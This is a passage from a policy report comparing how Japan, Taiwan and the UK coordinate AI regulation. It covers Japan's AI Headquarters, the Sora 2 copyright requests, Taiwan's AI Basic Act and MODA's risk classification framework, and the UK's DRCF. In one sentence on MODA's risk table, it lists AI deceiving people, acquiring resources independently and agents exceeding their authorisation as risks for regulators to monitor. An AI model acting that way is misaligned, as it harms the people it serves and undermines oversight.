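Binding powers remain where they were. In the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a briefing on the panel's work, officials describe the Act as an addition to the criminal law and the laws for particular industries. The main bodies that enforce those laws include:

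| Body | Existing powers that can reach AI |
|---|---|
| Financial Services Agency | Licenses banks, insurers and securities firms, and can order them to improve how they operate |
| Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare | Controls the approval of medical devices, including software, and enforces employment law |
| Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | Regulates telecoms companies |
| Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism | Sets safety standards for vehicles, including self-driving ones |
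| Personal Information Protection Commission | Can order organisations to stop misusing personal data |
| Japan Fair Trade Commission | Can order firms to end anti-competitive conduct and make them pay surcharges |

Japan has put its binding rules on AI in existing laws. A 2026 amendment to the personal information law allows organisations to share personal data without people's consent, provided that the recipients use it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. The amendment also introduced penalties for breaking these conditions. The Personal Information Protection Commission is drawing up the detailed rules without the involvement of the Headquarters.

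The Headquarters has three of the five degrees of power. It can convene, advise and request action. Its power to request action is more secure than the British coordinating body's because it has a statutory basis. The Act does not empower the Headquarters to issue directions or to act against firms itself.

The Headquarters' membership makes up for some of this. Several of Japan's sector regulators are ministries, or agencies that answer to a minister, whereas the UK's Financial Conduct Authority operates at arm's length from the government. A Japanese minister can agree to something at the Headquarters and have officials carry it out. Under a separate statute, the Cabinet Act, the prime minister can also direct ministries in line with policies the whole cabinet has decided. Neither route covers every regulator, since the data protection and competition commissions decide their cases independently.

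### The Basic Plan and its July 2026 revision

The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, four days after the Headquarters issued the guidelines that Article 13 requires. The guidelines recommend that organisations match their precautions to the risk, involve the people affected, manage an AI system throughout its life and respond quickly when problems appear. They are voluntary and apply to both Japanese and overseas businesses.

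The plan's four policies were governance, faster use of AI, stronger development of it, and preparing society for it. White & Case report that the draft AI budget for the 2026 financial year was 502.7 billion yen, of which 1.1 billion, or about 0.2 percent, was for governance. Guidelines cost far less than computing power, so this share makes governance look like a lower priority than it was, but it still leaves little money for checking whether companies follow the guidelines.

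The government replaced the plan after less than seven months. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that the spread of AI agents had made it harder to tell who is responsible for a system's actions and had raised the risk of autonomous cyberattacks. In response, it sets out "responsible agile governance", which combines rules that ministries keep revising, technical controls inside AI systems, and better management by the organisations that use them.

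Several of the plan's measures concern coordination. The government wants to speed up Article 16 studies and keep the Act under review. The Headquarters is to collect reports of incidents, technical evaluations and news from abroad, and use them to encourage ministries to "voluntarily inspect and review" their rules on AI. The Cabinet Secretariat, the prime minister's staff, is to set up a team to coordinate reform across ministries. Ministries are to take account of the AI Safety Institute's test results when they revise their rules.

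For most measures that involve several ministries, the plan marks one as the lead. Of the ten measures under responsible agile governance, the Cabinet Office leads five and the Cabinet Secretariat two. The police, the communications ministry and the agency for children lead one each. Companies and members of parliament can therefore see whom to hold responsible, which they could not do for individual risks from the British white paper's list of central functions. However, the plan gives a lead ministry no authority over the others, and some of the groups are large. Twelve bodies share a measure on cyber defence, and eight share one on the unauthorised copying of people's voices.

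The Headquarters is responsible for setting benchmarks, monitoring progress and revising the plan, in principle every year, after hearing from the expert panel. At the panel's November meeting, Naoto Ikegai, a law professor, had asked for more, including numerical targets for safety as well as for AI use, and a way to check whether businesses were following the guidelines. He thought that providers of AI models, and of AI with a large effect on people's lives, should also report on their progress.

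### Too many guidelines

Before the Act, ministries tended to write AI guidelines separately. The communications ministry published one set for developers in 2017 and another for users in 2019, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry added its own on governance in 2022. A company that both built and used AI had to compare three documents. In April 2024, the two ministries merged them into the AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary. They updated the guidelines in March 2025.

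Parallel work continued after the merger. The Digital Agency's *我が国及び諸外国における生成AIに係る動向* (September 2025), a survey of AI policy, lists the forthcoming guidelines under the Act alongside the AI Guidelines for Business, a communications ministry group on AI security, and study groups on AI in administrative law and on civil liability. Much of this is ordinary specialisation, since civil liability and security require different expertise. Having two sets of general guidelines is harder to justify, because they cover largely the same topics for largely the same companies.

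Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the expert panel, raised this problem while the Act's guidelines were still in draft. He pointed out that they differed slightly from the AI Guidelines for Business, for example by grouping fairness with safety and by defining transparency and accountability vaguely. He asked the government to explain any deliberate differences and remove the rest. He also wanted the Basic Plan to name the body responsible for each measure. Miho Naganuma of NEC warned that requirements unique to Japan would raise costs for companies that sell abroad.

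A similar problem arose within the Cabinet Office. The prime minister also chairs a headquarters for intellectual property, which has its own secretariat. On 26 December 2025 that headquarters published a draft Principle Code for generative AI. Under the draft, companies would describe the kinds of data they train models on, set up controls to protect intellectual property, and answer certain questions from people who believe they have a legal claim. A company that did not follow a principle would have to explain why, but would pay no fine.

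The draft code referred to the spirit of the AI Promotion Act. In its response to the consultation, *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）に対する提出意見案* (2026), the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, asked which article of the Act the code was based on. It also found the standard for an acceptable explanation unclear, and asked that companies be allowed to use their existing investor reports instead of a new format.

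An adviser to the Digital Agency has complained more generally that ministries need someone to play a "quarterback function". The comment, recorded in the agency's *Second Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board*, concerned the government's own use of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about oversight. The complaints about guidelines are more specific, but they describe duplicated paperwork and uncertain wording, not two Japanese regulators giving a company contradictory orders.

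### The Sora 2 requests

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes videos from written instructions, on 30 September 2025. Users soon shared clips of characters from Pokémon, Dragon Ball and other Japanese series. The company had started with an opt-out policy, under which rights holders had to ask it not to use their characters.

On Monday 6 October the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to prevent copyright infringement. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for both AI and intellectual property strategy, announced the request four days later. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) gives these dates. The intellectual property secretariat made the request online, according to Comics Beat.

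Akihisa Shiozaki, a politician from the ruling party, wanted the government to go further. Neowin's *"Stop ripping off manga and anime," Japan's government warns OpenAI* reports that he urged it to use Article 16 to ask OpenAI for Sora 2's basic specifications, its filters and its record of deleting videos. Kiuchi announced a request but no formal study under the Act.

The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, said on television on 12 October that the government had asked OpenAI to get permission from rights holders before using their characters, to create a way of paying them, and to delete videos at their request (The Japan Times, 2025). He said OpenAI had complied with the last of these.

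Kiyoshi Shin, who teaches and develops games, noted at a government panel on 24 October that OpenAI had also made it harder to generate protected characters, but warned that the model could still reproduce them. The panel's minutes, the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第８回）* (2025), also help explain why officials resorted to requests. Okada, who also sat on the panel, said that Japanese copyright law allows copying for data analysis and that training a model on pirated works is not automatically illegal. Rights holders may still have a claim over what a model produces, but they struggle to enforce their rights when a developer keeps its training secret.

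The effect of the government's intervention is unclear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised changes on 4 October, two days before the request, and The Decoder reported afterwards that the opt-out policy remained in place. Rights holders were also pressing the company through their anti-piracy body, CODA, which wrote to OpenAI on 27 October to demand that it stop training on their works without permission.

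OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. The closure is poor evidence that the requests worked, because Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) attributes it to the company's effort to simplify its product range. In CODA's *Receipt of Report from OpenAI Regarding the Termination of the "Sora2" Service* (2026), the rights holders called the closure a milestone but noted that other companies offered similar tools. CODA then began an investigation for the economy ministry into generative AI services, so yet another part of the government was studying harm from AI.

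### Whether advice is enough

Supporters of Japan's approach argue, as the British government does, that rigid rules hold back innovation and soon fall out of date. Japan's government replaced its first plan in seven months, which gives this argument some support, since few legislatures could have rewritten a statute that quickly. The hiring study illustrates the case for restraint, because few employers used the technology and officials had found no serious harm that would justify a new law. Companies that discriminate or mishandle personal data remain subject to existing law.

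Japan also benefits from rules made elsewhere. Koji Okumura, a law professor on the intellectual property panel, observed that Japanese companies selling AI models in the EU have to meet European disclosure standards anyway. He recommended a smaller set of Japanese standards compatible with the European ones, so that companies do not have to do the work twice.

The approach is weakest when officials need information that a company does not want to share. Shiozaki's questions about Sora 2 were sensible, but Article 16 gave officials no way to compel OpenAI to answer them. Reputational pressure may persuade a company with Japanese customers and partners to cooperate, but it can do little about anonymous developers of sexual deepfake software, whom official advice may never reach.

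South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, shows that a country can add such powers without penalties on the European scale. Its science ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations, which Japan's Headquarters cannot do. These powers matter more than the maximum fine of 30 million won (about 21,000 US dollars), which is negligible for a large developer.

The Headquarters coordinates the response to harm from AI, but it exists mainly to get more people to use AI. A regulator responsible only for preventing harm might press companies harder, but it would have less reason to consider the burden of its demands.

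At the October panel, Okada said the government should not impose binding disclosure rules immediately, but should work out in advance what they would look like so that it could act quickly if matters got worse. The second Basic Plan allows for this by putting the Act under review.

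## Taiwan: coordination divided between a science council and a digital ministry

Like Japan, Taiwan has a basic law on AI and a committee chaired by the head of government, but it divides coordination among three bodies. The committee sets strategy. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which mainly funds research and plans science policy, is the lead authority. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) writes the method that regulators use to classify AI risks. Taiwan's parliament, the Legislative Yuan, passed the law on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026.

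### Three levels above the regulators

Article 6 of the twenty-article AI Basic Act (*人工智慧基本法*, 2026) requires the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, to set up a National AI Strategy Special Committee. The premier convenes the committee, whose members are drawn from ministers, agency heads, mayors and county magistrates, academics, and representatives of industry and civil society. The committee must "coordinate, promote and supervise" AI affairs nationwide and adopt national guidelines for developing AI. It must meet at least once a year and whenever there is an emergency or a major incident.

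Article 2 makes the NSTC the competent authority, the usual term in Taiwanese legislation for the body in charge of an act, but leaves any matter within a sector regulator's remit to that regulator. The NSTC also provides the committee's staff.

MODA's main task under Article 16 is to produce an AI risk classification framework that fits international standards, and to help regulators write risk-based rules. Regulators must follow the framework when they write those rules. But the Act requires rules only as far as they are needed to manage the risks in each field, so a regulator can conclude that its field needs none.

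Nearly all the Act's duties fall on the government. It must follow seven principles, which largely overlap with Britain's five and add sustainability, human autonomy and privacy. It must prevent uses of AI that unlawfully harm people, public order, national security or the environment. Under Article 11, where laws conflict over AI, officials should favour the interpretation that helps new technologies and services reach the public, provided that it respects the seven principles.

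Li and Hsiung confirm in *AI Watch*, a White & Case guide, that the Act puts no duties on private firms. Article 5 requires clear warnings on AI products that a regulator has classified as high-risk, but the Act does not specify who must add the warnings and sets no penalty for omitting them. MODA interprets the provision as an instruction to regulators to require warnings from the firms they oversee. A firm has a duty only when its regulator imposes one, and the regulator needs another law to enforce it.

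### How the science council came to lead

A group of 21 legislators introduced the first AI bill in May 2019, according to Chang Chung-hsin's *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026), an article on the Act and intellectual property. The Taiwan People's Party, an opposition party, introduced its own in September 2022, and many individual members later added theirs.

The government's bill moved from the NSTC to MODA during drafting. MODA's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* reports that the NSTC consulted industry and academics and published a draft on 15 July 2024. MODA took over in 2025 and began work on the risk framework at the same time. According to the financial news site Anue, Huang Yen-nun, MODA's minister that year, told legislators that the NSTC's draft had already gone to the cabinet and that his ministry had amended some articles after two meetings.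 The cabinet approved the bill on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm TIPLO's *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025).

MODA had been in charge of the bill for months, but the legislature, where opposition parties hold a majority, gave the leading role to the NSTC. Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) describes the NSTC as the "governing authority for AI", a term that suggests more power than the Act gives it.

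Either body was a reasonable choice. The NSTC had started the work and deals with researchers in every field, which suits a technology not confined to one industry, but it has little experience of making rules for companies. MODA is responsible for digital industry and cybersecurity and knows the companies better, but it also has a stake in their growth, so giving it the lead would not have separated the promotion of AI from its oversight. At the hearing where he discussed the bill, Huang said MODA would lead two of the government's ten major AI projects, including one to build up Taiwan's software platforms, and would seek NT$16 billion (roughly US$500 million) over four years.

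The legislature's choice also raised doubts about who would write the secondary rules, the detailed regulations that put the Act into effect. Taiwanese acts often assign these rules to the competent authority. This Act assigns the general method to MODA and the rules themselves to the sector regulators, so the NSTC, as lead authority, writes neither. The NSTC's clearest influence over the rules is temporary. Article 18 gives the government two years to bring its laws into line with the Act. Until then, when existing law does not cover a case, the regulator must consult the NSTC and interpret the law in accordance with the Act.

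That provision is useful because regulators can address a gap before the legislature closes it. Its reach is limited, however, because the Act imposes no duties on firms and a regulator can hardly create one by interpreting it. The division also means a regulator may have to consult MODA about whether an AI product is high-risk and the NSTC about which law applies to it. The Act has no rule for resolving conflicting advice from the two, although the premier's committee would be the obvious place to do so.

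### MODA's four steps

MODA published version 1.0 of its framework on 7 July 2026. The framework (*人工智慧風險分類框架*, 2026) covers civilian uses of AI and leaves military ones to defence law. It is addressed to regulators, and Tseng and Cheng, in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, note that it does not directly bind AI uses outside government. A regulator goes through four steps, and repeats them for each use of AI in its field:

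1. List the uses. The regulator describes what the AI does, the technology behind it, and who builds it, deploys it, uses it or is affected by it. Planned uses count as well as current ones.
2. Identify the risks. The regulator checks the use against a table of twenty types of risk.
3. Assess how serious they are. If a risk could cause serious harm to national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment, the use is high-risk.
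4. Respond. The regulator compares the risks with the laws and measures it already has, and plans new ones where these fall short.

The table in the second step has three parts. Eight types of risk come from the design of an AI system, such as security flaws, opaque decisions and discrimination. Six arise once people use it, including excessive trust in its advice, fraud with deepfakes, and cyberattacks. The other six affect society as a whole, such as job losses, environmental damage and organised disinformation. MODA also included two risks that have become prominent with the most advanced systems: dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or acquiring resources independently, and agents that exceed their authorisation. It plans to review the table regularly and asks regulators to watch for risks the table does not yet include.

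The framework's most important choice is in the third step, where a regulator must judge the risk as if no law or safeguard existed, without needing evidence that anyone has been harmed. It considers existing protections only in the fourth step, where it rates them as sufficient, partial, insufficient or absent. This order prevents a regulator from skipping the classification because it is confident in its own rules. It also produces a record of where those rules are weak, which the British regulators' 2024 plans mostly failed to provide.

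The drawback is that many ordinary uses could count as high-risk. MODA's examples of serious harm include refusing people credit without an explanation or a means of appeal. On that basis, a bank's loan-screening tool would probably be high-risk however carefully the bank used it. If a large share of AI products carry warnings, people may stop paying attention to the warnings. There is also no numerical threshold for serious harm, so two regulators could classify similar tools differently. A regulator that cannot decide can answer "hard to tell", but must then monitor the use and reassess it in the next round.

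Regulators can help an industry write its own code of conduct, advise small firms, or give companies that follow a code priority in government purchasing. They can also demand information, require labels on AI-generated content, or make firms pass an outside review before they deploy a system. They should restrict or ban a use if it could cause the harms in Article 5 and current technology cannot control the risk. For any high-risk use, they must require warnings, settle who is liable, and set up a route to a remedy, compensation or insurance.

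MODA wants regulators to use these measures sparingly. It describes support and guidance as the priority and asks regulators to estimate what society loses if an industry does not adopt AI. The form for recording a new measure has a space for its possible effect on innovation. In its white paper, the British government made the same point about lost benefits but did not ask regulators to record them case by case.

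### A diagnostic tool in a hospital

Suppose a hospital in Taipei buys a program that examines chest scans and suggests a diagnosis to the doctor. The Ministry of Health and Welfare is the sector regulator, so it carries out the four steps.

The ministry first records what the program does, the type of model it uses, its supplier, the hospital, the doctors and the patients. In MODA's table, it would probably mark the risks of opaque decisions, misuse of personal data, discrimination, false information and excessive trust. The third step is fairly easy because MODA's examples of serious harm include a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis for which nobody is clearly responsible and an automated medical decision that delays emergency treatment. The ministry would almost certainly classify the program as high-risk, even if the program had passed every check that medical device law requires.

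Several bodies have a part in what follows, but only one can make rules for the program's medical use:

| Body | Part in the decision | Can it set rules for the program's medical use? |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Health and Welfare | Classifies the program and chooses the response | Yes, under health care and medical device law |
| MODA | The health ministry must consult it before requiring a high-risk warning; it also supplies the framework and suggests testing methods | No |
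| Data protection authority | The health ministry must consult it on avoiding unnecessary use of patients' data | No, though data protection law applies to the patients' data |
| NSTC | The health ministry must consult it if existing law does not cover the case | No |
| Strategy committee | Can discuss the case and coordinate the others | No |

The health ministry must consult MODA but does not need its agreement. If MODA thought the program was high-risk and the health ministry disagreed, MODA could not overrule it under the Act. The framework does not mention the consultation that Article 5 requires. It describes the regulator as making the classification and recommends discussing difficult cases with experts from several fields.

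In the fourth step, the health ministry might find that device law already covers accuracy well but does little about doctors who trust the program too much. It could then require training, or a record of whether doctors follow each of the program's suggestions. It would also have to settle whether the supplier, the hospital or the doctor is liable for a mistake. Article 17 exempts research from the liability rules until someone applies the results, but the exemption ends once testing moves to real conditions. It would therefore cover a laboratory trying the program on old scans but not a hospital testing it on current patients.

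Taiwan's procedure makes clear who decides about this program, but it relies on the health ministry having both strong powers and definite jurisdiction over the case. Not every use of AI will fall under a ministry with both.

### What the government had done by late 2026

Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026) reports that the premier, Cho Jung-tai, gave the cabinet a timetable on 21 May 2026. Government agencies had until July to assess the risks of their own use of AI, and a year to set up internal controls. Ministries have until January 2028 to write rules and industry guidelines for their fields and adjust existing laws, a deadline that matches the two-year limit in Article 18.

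| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Strategy committee | First met on 23 June 2026 |
| National guidelines for developing AI | The NSTC leads the drafting; the committee reviews the draft |
| Risk framework | Published on 7 July 2026 |
| Sector rules based on the framework | Due by January 2028 |
| Review of existing laws | Due by January 2028 |

The committee's first meeting concentrated on building AI in Taiwan. Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA) reported that Cho set out a vision of "sovereign AI" based on local data and democratic values, to be demonstrated first in education, medicine, finance and justice. NOWnews' *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議* (2026) reported that the mayors of Taipei and Taichung, Chiang Wan-an and Lu Shiow-yen, are members but did not attend. Their absence matters because local governments are the competent authorities for the Act in their own areas. One meeting satisfied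 the legal minimum for the year, but a committee that met so rarely could do little to settle disagreements between regulators.

MODA made quicker progress. It sent its draft framework to the cabinet in March and published the final version less than six months after the Act took effect. When the legislature passed the Act, it also asked for an assessment of AI's effects on human rights within three months. MODA carried this out with the NSTC, the health and education ministries and the communications regulator. The resulting report, *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, is a preliminary survey of risks in areas such as recruitment, finance and online platforms, and it leaves specific measures to each regulator.

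Some fields had guidance before the Act. The financial regulator, for example, had issued AI guidelines. Rules under the new framework will take longer. On 17 September the NSTC's deputy head, Su Chen-kang, said that the government would use the two years to build systems for managing risk and data (謝, 2026, *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*). In response to calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow the development of the most advanced models, the cabinet's spokesperson said that the government valued AI governance highly, but put more stress on Taiwan's place in the supply chain for chips and AI infrastructure (謝, 2026).

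The government has met the deadlines in the first half of the process, apart from those on which it has published little, such as agencies' assessments of their own AI, so it is too early to call the programme late. The harder work is still to come. By January 2028, each regulator has to apply a procedure covering twenty types of risk to every significant use of AI in its field, and then change its rules.

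### A communications regulator with no commissioners

In its human rights assessment, MODA argues that AI creates no legal vacuum, because laws on personal data and employment still apply when a machine is involved. The laws do apply, but people also need a regulator able to enforce them, and Taiwan's communications regulator has been largely unable to act since August 2026.

The National Communications Commission (NCC) regulates broadcasting and telecoms. It should have seven commissioners and needs four to make regulatory policy. Four commissioners' terms ended on 31 July 2024, leaving three. According to Focus Taiwan's *Executive Yuan nominates 7 to NCC amid ongoing deadlock* (2026), the legislature delayed a vote on four nominees for more than a year, until the cabinet withdrew them in May 2025. The legislature rejected another four in November 2025. The cabinet nominated candidates for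 all seven seats on 24 July 2026, a week before the last three commissioners' terms ran out.

From 1 August the NCC had no commissioners, for the first time since its creation in 2006. CNA's *NCC 3委員任期31日屆滿 面臨成立20年來首度無委員* (2026) reported that the NCC had warned it could not carry out its supervisory work without commissioners. In mid-August the cabinet appointed the NCC's secretary-general, Wen Chun-yu, to keep basic operations going. Taipei Times (2026) reported that staff would handle only matters they could decide under delegated authority, giving priority to those that affect daily life.

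At a legislative hearing on 19 August, an academic said that more than 700 cases were waiting for NCC review, from approvals of Bluetooth equipment to changes in the ownership of news channels. *NCC人事案公聽會 學者：具適任條件應同意、懸缺已致民生決策停擺* (王, 2026) also reports the political quarrels behind the deadlock. One speaker wanted the nominees to give their views on the NCC's earlier decision to take a television channel off the air, and an opposition legislator complained that the cabinet had refused to sign an amendment to the cable broadcasting law. The dispute is about control of the media and has little to do with AI.

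The vacancies at the NCC nevertheless affect AI oversight. USALI's *The Cost of Government Deadlock* points out that even when the NCC still had three commissioners, it could not issue policies on social media or disinformation. Under the AI Basic Act, the NCC should classify uses of AI in broadcasting and telecoms and write rules for them. Staff can prepare by listing uses and identifying risks, but the NCC cannot make new rules without commissioners. According to 張 (2026), *NCC委員仍懸缺 立院續審被提名人*, the seats were still empty on 21 October, and legislators were questioning the nominees about topics including AI-generated video. Commissioners who took office soon afterwards would have about a year to write AI rules while also dealing with the backlog.

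None of the three coordinating bodies can do the NCC's work in the meantime, because the Act leaves matters within a regulator's remit to that regulator and makes it responsible for interpreting the law until there are new rules. The NCC's remit and powers still exist, but nobody can use most of those powers.

The planned Personal Data Protection Commission had not been created by 29 October 2026, when a political group was still urging the legislature to pass the law that would establish it. The group had found that the Central Election Commission's website exposed the identity numbers of 1,573 candidates. 李 (2026) reports in *游盈隆為個資外洩道歉* that the election commission apologised, but that the group said the election commission had not explained how it would notify the candidates, as the data protection law requires.

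That law remains in force, and ministries can apply it in their own fields. SETN, a Taiwanese news site, reported that breaches at the foreign ministry, the chipmaker TSMC and other organisations had exposed about eight million records, and that the cabinet then told each ministry to make sure those organisations notified the people affected. Taiwan therefore enforces data protection, but it lacks a single independent body to do so consistently. In the hospital example, the health ministry would be promoting medical AI, classifying the program and supervising the hospital's use of patient data. An independent commission could check the ministry's judgement on the use of patient data, and would be better placed to investigate a government body that had itself exposed data.

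### How far the coordinators' powers extend

The strategy committee can convene regulators and advise them, which are the first two degrees of coordinating power. It can probably also use the third, asking a regulator to deal with a particular problem, because its task is to supervise AI affairs. However, the Act has no article like Japan's Article 25, which lets the Headquarters request documents and cooperation.

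MODA has a limited power that comes close to the fourth degree. Regulators that write AI rules must follow its framework, so MODA decides which questions they have to answer. Britain's proposed duty to have "due regard" to five principles would have been looser. MODA cannot, however, dictate a regulator's answers or order it to adopt a particular rule. The NSTC is weaker than its title implies, because its only formal powers are to be consulted and to run the committee's office.

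The Act gives no coordinating body the power to investigate or penalise firms, so Taiwan does not reach the fifth degree. As in Japan, the rank of the committee's leader partly makes up for this. The premier leads both the committee and the cabinet, and can use the ordinary chain of command to press the health ministry or MODA to act. The premier has much less authority over the NCC, which is independent by law and whose commissioners need approval from a legislature that the premier's party does not control.

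## When several regulators cover the same AI system

In Taiwan, the health ministry would decide how to classify a hospital's diagnostic program, but it has to consult other bodies first. British law does not designate such a decision-maker when several regulators cover the same AI system. Each regulator applies its own legislation, and a firm has to satisfy all of them.

Overlap between regulators can cause three problems. Regulators may interpret the same principle differently, so that a firm satisfies one but not another. A firm may need answers from several regulators before it can launch a product. Or each regulator may leave a case to the others, so that nobody acts.

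Inaction has left much less evidence than the other two problems, because regulators seldom announce that they are waiting for someone else. It could easily happen with the British bank whose loan-screening tool refuses applicants from some ethnic groups more often. The FCA might consider the refusals the equality regulator's responsibility, while the equality regulator might expect the FCA, which supervises the bank, to notice them first.

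### What fairness means to five regulators

Fairness is one of the UK's five principles for AI, but regulators define it differently because they enforce different laws. Five of them compared their definitions in *Fairness in AI*, from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF is a voluntary group of four regulators, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) joined them for this comparison. The right-hand column applies each definition to the bank's loan-screening tool.

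| Regulator | What fairness means | How the loan tool could be unfair |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Using personal data only as people would reasonably expect, and without unjustified harm to them | It scores applicants on data they never expected a lender to use |
| EHRC | No unlawful discrimination on any of the nine characteristics that the Equality Act protects | It refuses some ethnic groups more often without a good reason |
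| FCA | Acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and aiming for good outcomes for retail customers | It approves loans that customers will struggle to repay |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Treating consumers fairly and competing without unfair obstacles to rivals | Little on these facts |
| Ofcom | No direct power over fairness in AI; a non-statutory framework for phone, broadband and pay-TV customers | Outside its remit |

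Most of these requirements add to one another without conflicting. A tool can treat every ethnic group alike and still harm customers by lending them too much, or use only the data applicants expect and still discriminate. The bank can usually comply with all the definitions, as long as it knows about them.

A bank using an AI tool will not learn all its legal duties on discrimination from one regulator. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* explains how data protection law treats discrimination by AI, but it is not meant to help organisations comply with the Equality Act. A bank could therefore follow this guidance in full and still not know whether its tool was lawful under that Act.

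The ICO has dealt with one apparent conflict between data protection law and equality law. To find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group, the bank needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?*, data protection law does not stop organisations from processing data as needed to meet their duties under equality law.

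A deeper disagreement is over what counts as a fair result. According to the DRCF article, fairness sometimes means the same outcomes for everyone and sometimes the same treatment, even if outcomes differ. Suppose one group of applicants earns less on average than another. If the bank applies a single income threshold, it will approve the two groups at different rates. It can equalise the rates only by treating applicants with the same income differently. The five regulators described their definitions side by side but did not agree on a common test or decide which definition should prevail.

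### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom founded the DRCF in mid-2020, and the FCA became a full member in April 2021. (The ICO became the Information Commission, with the same functions, on 30 September 2026, but the DRCF still uses the old initials.) Rijo (2026) reports in *DRCF* that the forum has about twenty full-time staff and that its four members share its costs equally. Each autumn the forum asks businesses and others where regulators' rules overlap or conflict, and each spring it publishes a work plan.

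The DRCF has no legal personality and no powers of its own. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), the heads of the four regulators must agree unanimously on strategy, policy and the budget, and even unanimous decisions do not bind members. Any member can leave by giving notice. The DRCF also does not give its members formal advice, so it can only convene them, which is the weakest of the five degrees of coordinating power.

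The DRCF also leaves out many of the regulators that oversee AI. Membership is open to independent public bodies with statutory powers over digital services, if their work overlaps significantly with that of the existing members and all of those members agree. Of the five regulators with a possible interest in the bank's loan tool, only the EHRC and the Prudential Regulation Authority are not members. The medicines regulator is not a member either, and it might not count as independent because it is an agency of the health department. The DRCF can invite outsiders to join particular projects, as it did with the EHRC on fairness, but outsiders have no say in what the forum works on.

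In December 2021 a House of Lords committee called the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) "a small step in the right direction". It wanted Parliament to turn the DRCF into a statutory Digital Regulation Board with an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between its members. Rijo reports that the government refused in March 2022, arguing that such a body might confuse regulators' independence and accountability. The objection has some force, because if a board told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to drop a case, it would be unclear whether the ICO or the board should answer to Parliament for the result.

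Academics have judged the forum more favourably. In *Researching the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF)*, Schlesinger and Kretschmer describe it as a notable innovation and note that Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Ireland have adopted similar models. Their research draws on interviews and close contact with the DRCF's staff, so it is stronger evidence of how regulators work together than of whether the forum benefits firms or the public.

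### A year of joint advice

The AI and Digital Hub was the forum's most direct attempt to spare firms from approaching several regulators. According to the DRCF (2023), the consultancy EY Seren first spent twelve weeks on research involving more than sixty innovators. It recommended a single point of contact. The pilot opened in April 2024 and ran for a year. A firm could ask the Hub a question for free if its product was innovative, used AI or other digital technology, offered some public benefit, and fell within the remits of at least two DRCF members. The advice was informal and did not bind the regulators.

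Burges Salmon's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI* lists eight anonymised case studies, including one about an online forum for discussing health. The forum raised questions of data protection for the ICO, online safety for Ofcom and consumer law for the CMA. A question about whether its software counted as a medical device would have needed a regulator outside the DRCF.

For each enquiry, one member acted as lead regulator and organised the drafting. Policy and legal specialists from the other regulators contributed, and every regulator involved had to approve the final text. A board of directors from the four regulators and the DRCF's central team met every two weeks to settle problems.

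The forum's own evaluation, the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), draws on a review that it commissioned from an outside consultancy. It gives these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications | 30 |
| Full answers | 9 |
| Partial help | 11 |
| Target time for an answer | 8 weeks (56 days) |
| Actual time for accepted applications | 93 to 169 days |
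| Total cost, including preparation | £1,269,248 |

Even the fastest answer took more than thirteen weeks, and the slowest took three times as long as the target. The service cost about £63,000 for each firm it helped. That figure overstates the cost of an answer because it includes setup, marketing, the evaluation and case studies for other firms. Still, a service at anything like this cost could not deal with every firm with a question about AI.

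The DRCF attributes the delays partly to the regulators and partly to the applicants. Each regulator had its own procedure for approving advice, and some were still writing the policies that the advice depended on. The regulators also differed in how much risk they would accept when advising on new technology, and had to negotiate wording they could all approve. Some applicants were hard to schedule meetings with, and others knew too little about the rules to ask a clear question. Most applicants were small businesses, which are the least likely to have a lawyer to help them ask one.

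The service improved during the year. Staff began talking to applicants earlier to clarify their questions, and the regulators became more comfortable showing one another early drafts, which exposed disagreements sooner. They also started writing the case studies while still preparing the answers. The evaluation does not compare early and late response times, so it is unclear how much faster the Hub became.

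Firms told the evaluators that they understood the rules better and had saved time and money. One said that without the Hub it would have launched in the UK without knowing the regulatory requirements, and another made the UK a priority market after getting advice. These reports come from a small group of firms that chose to apply, but they suggest that a joint answer was useful even when it came late. The DRCF also acknowledges that fully cohesive answers were still a goal. The regulators replied to applicants on every issue on which they could take a position, which implies that there were others on which they could not.

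### From answering questions to asking them

The evaluation recommended continuing the Hub on a modestly larger scale and adding other services, such as short projects on a single topic. In October 2025 the DRCF launched a successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, which covers one subject at a time, starting with AI agents. In its launch announcement, the DRCF promised "tailored engagement and regulatory advice".

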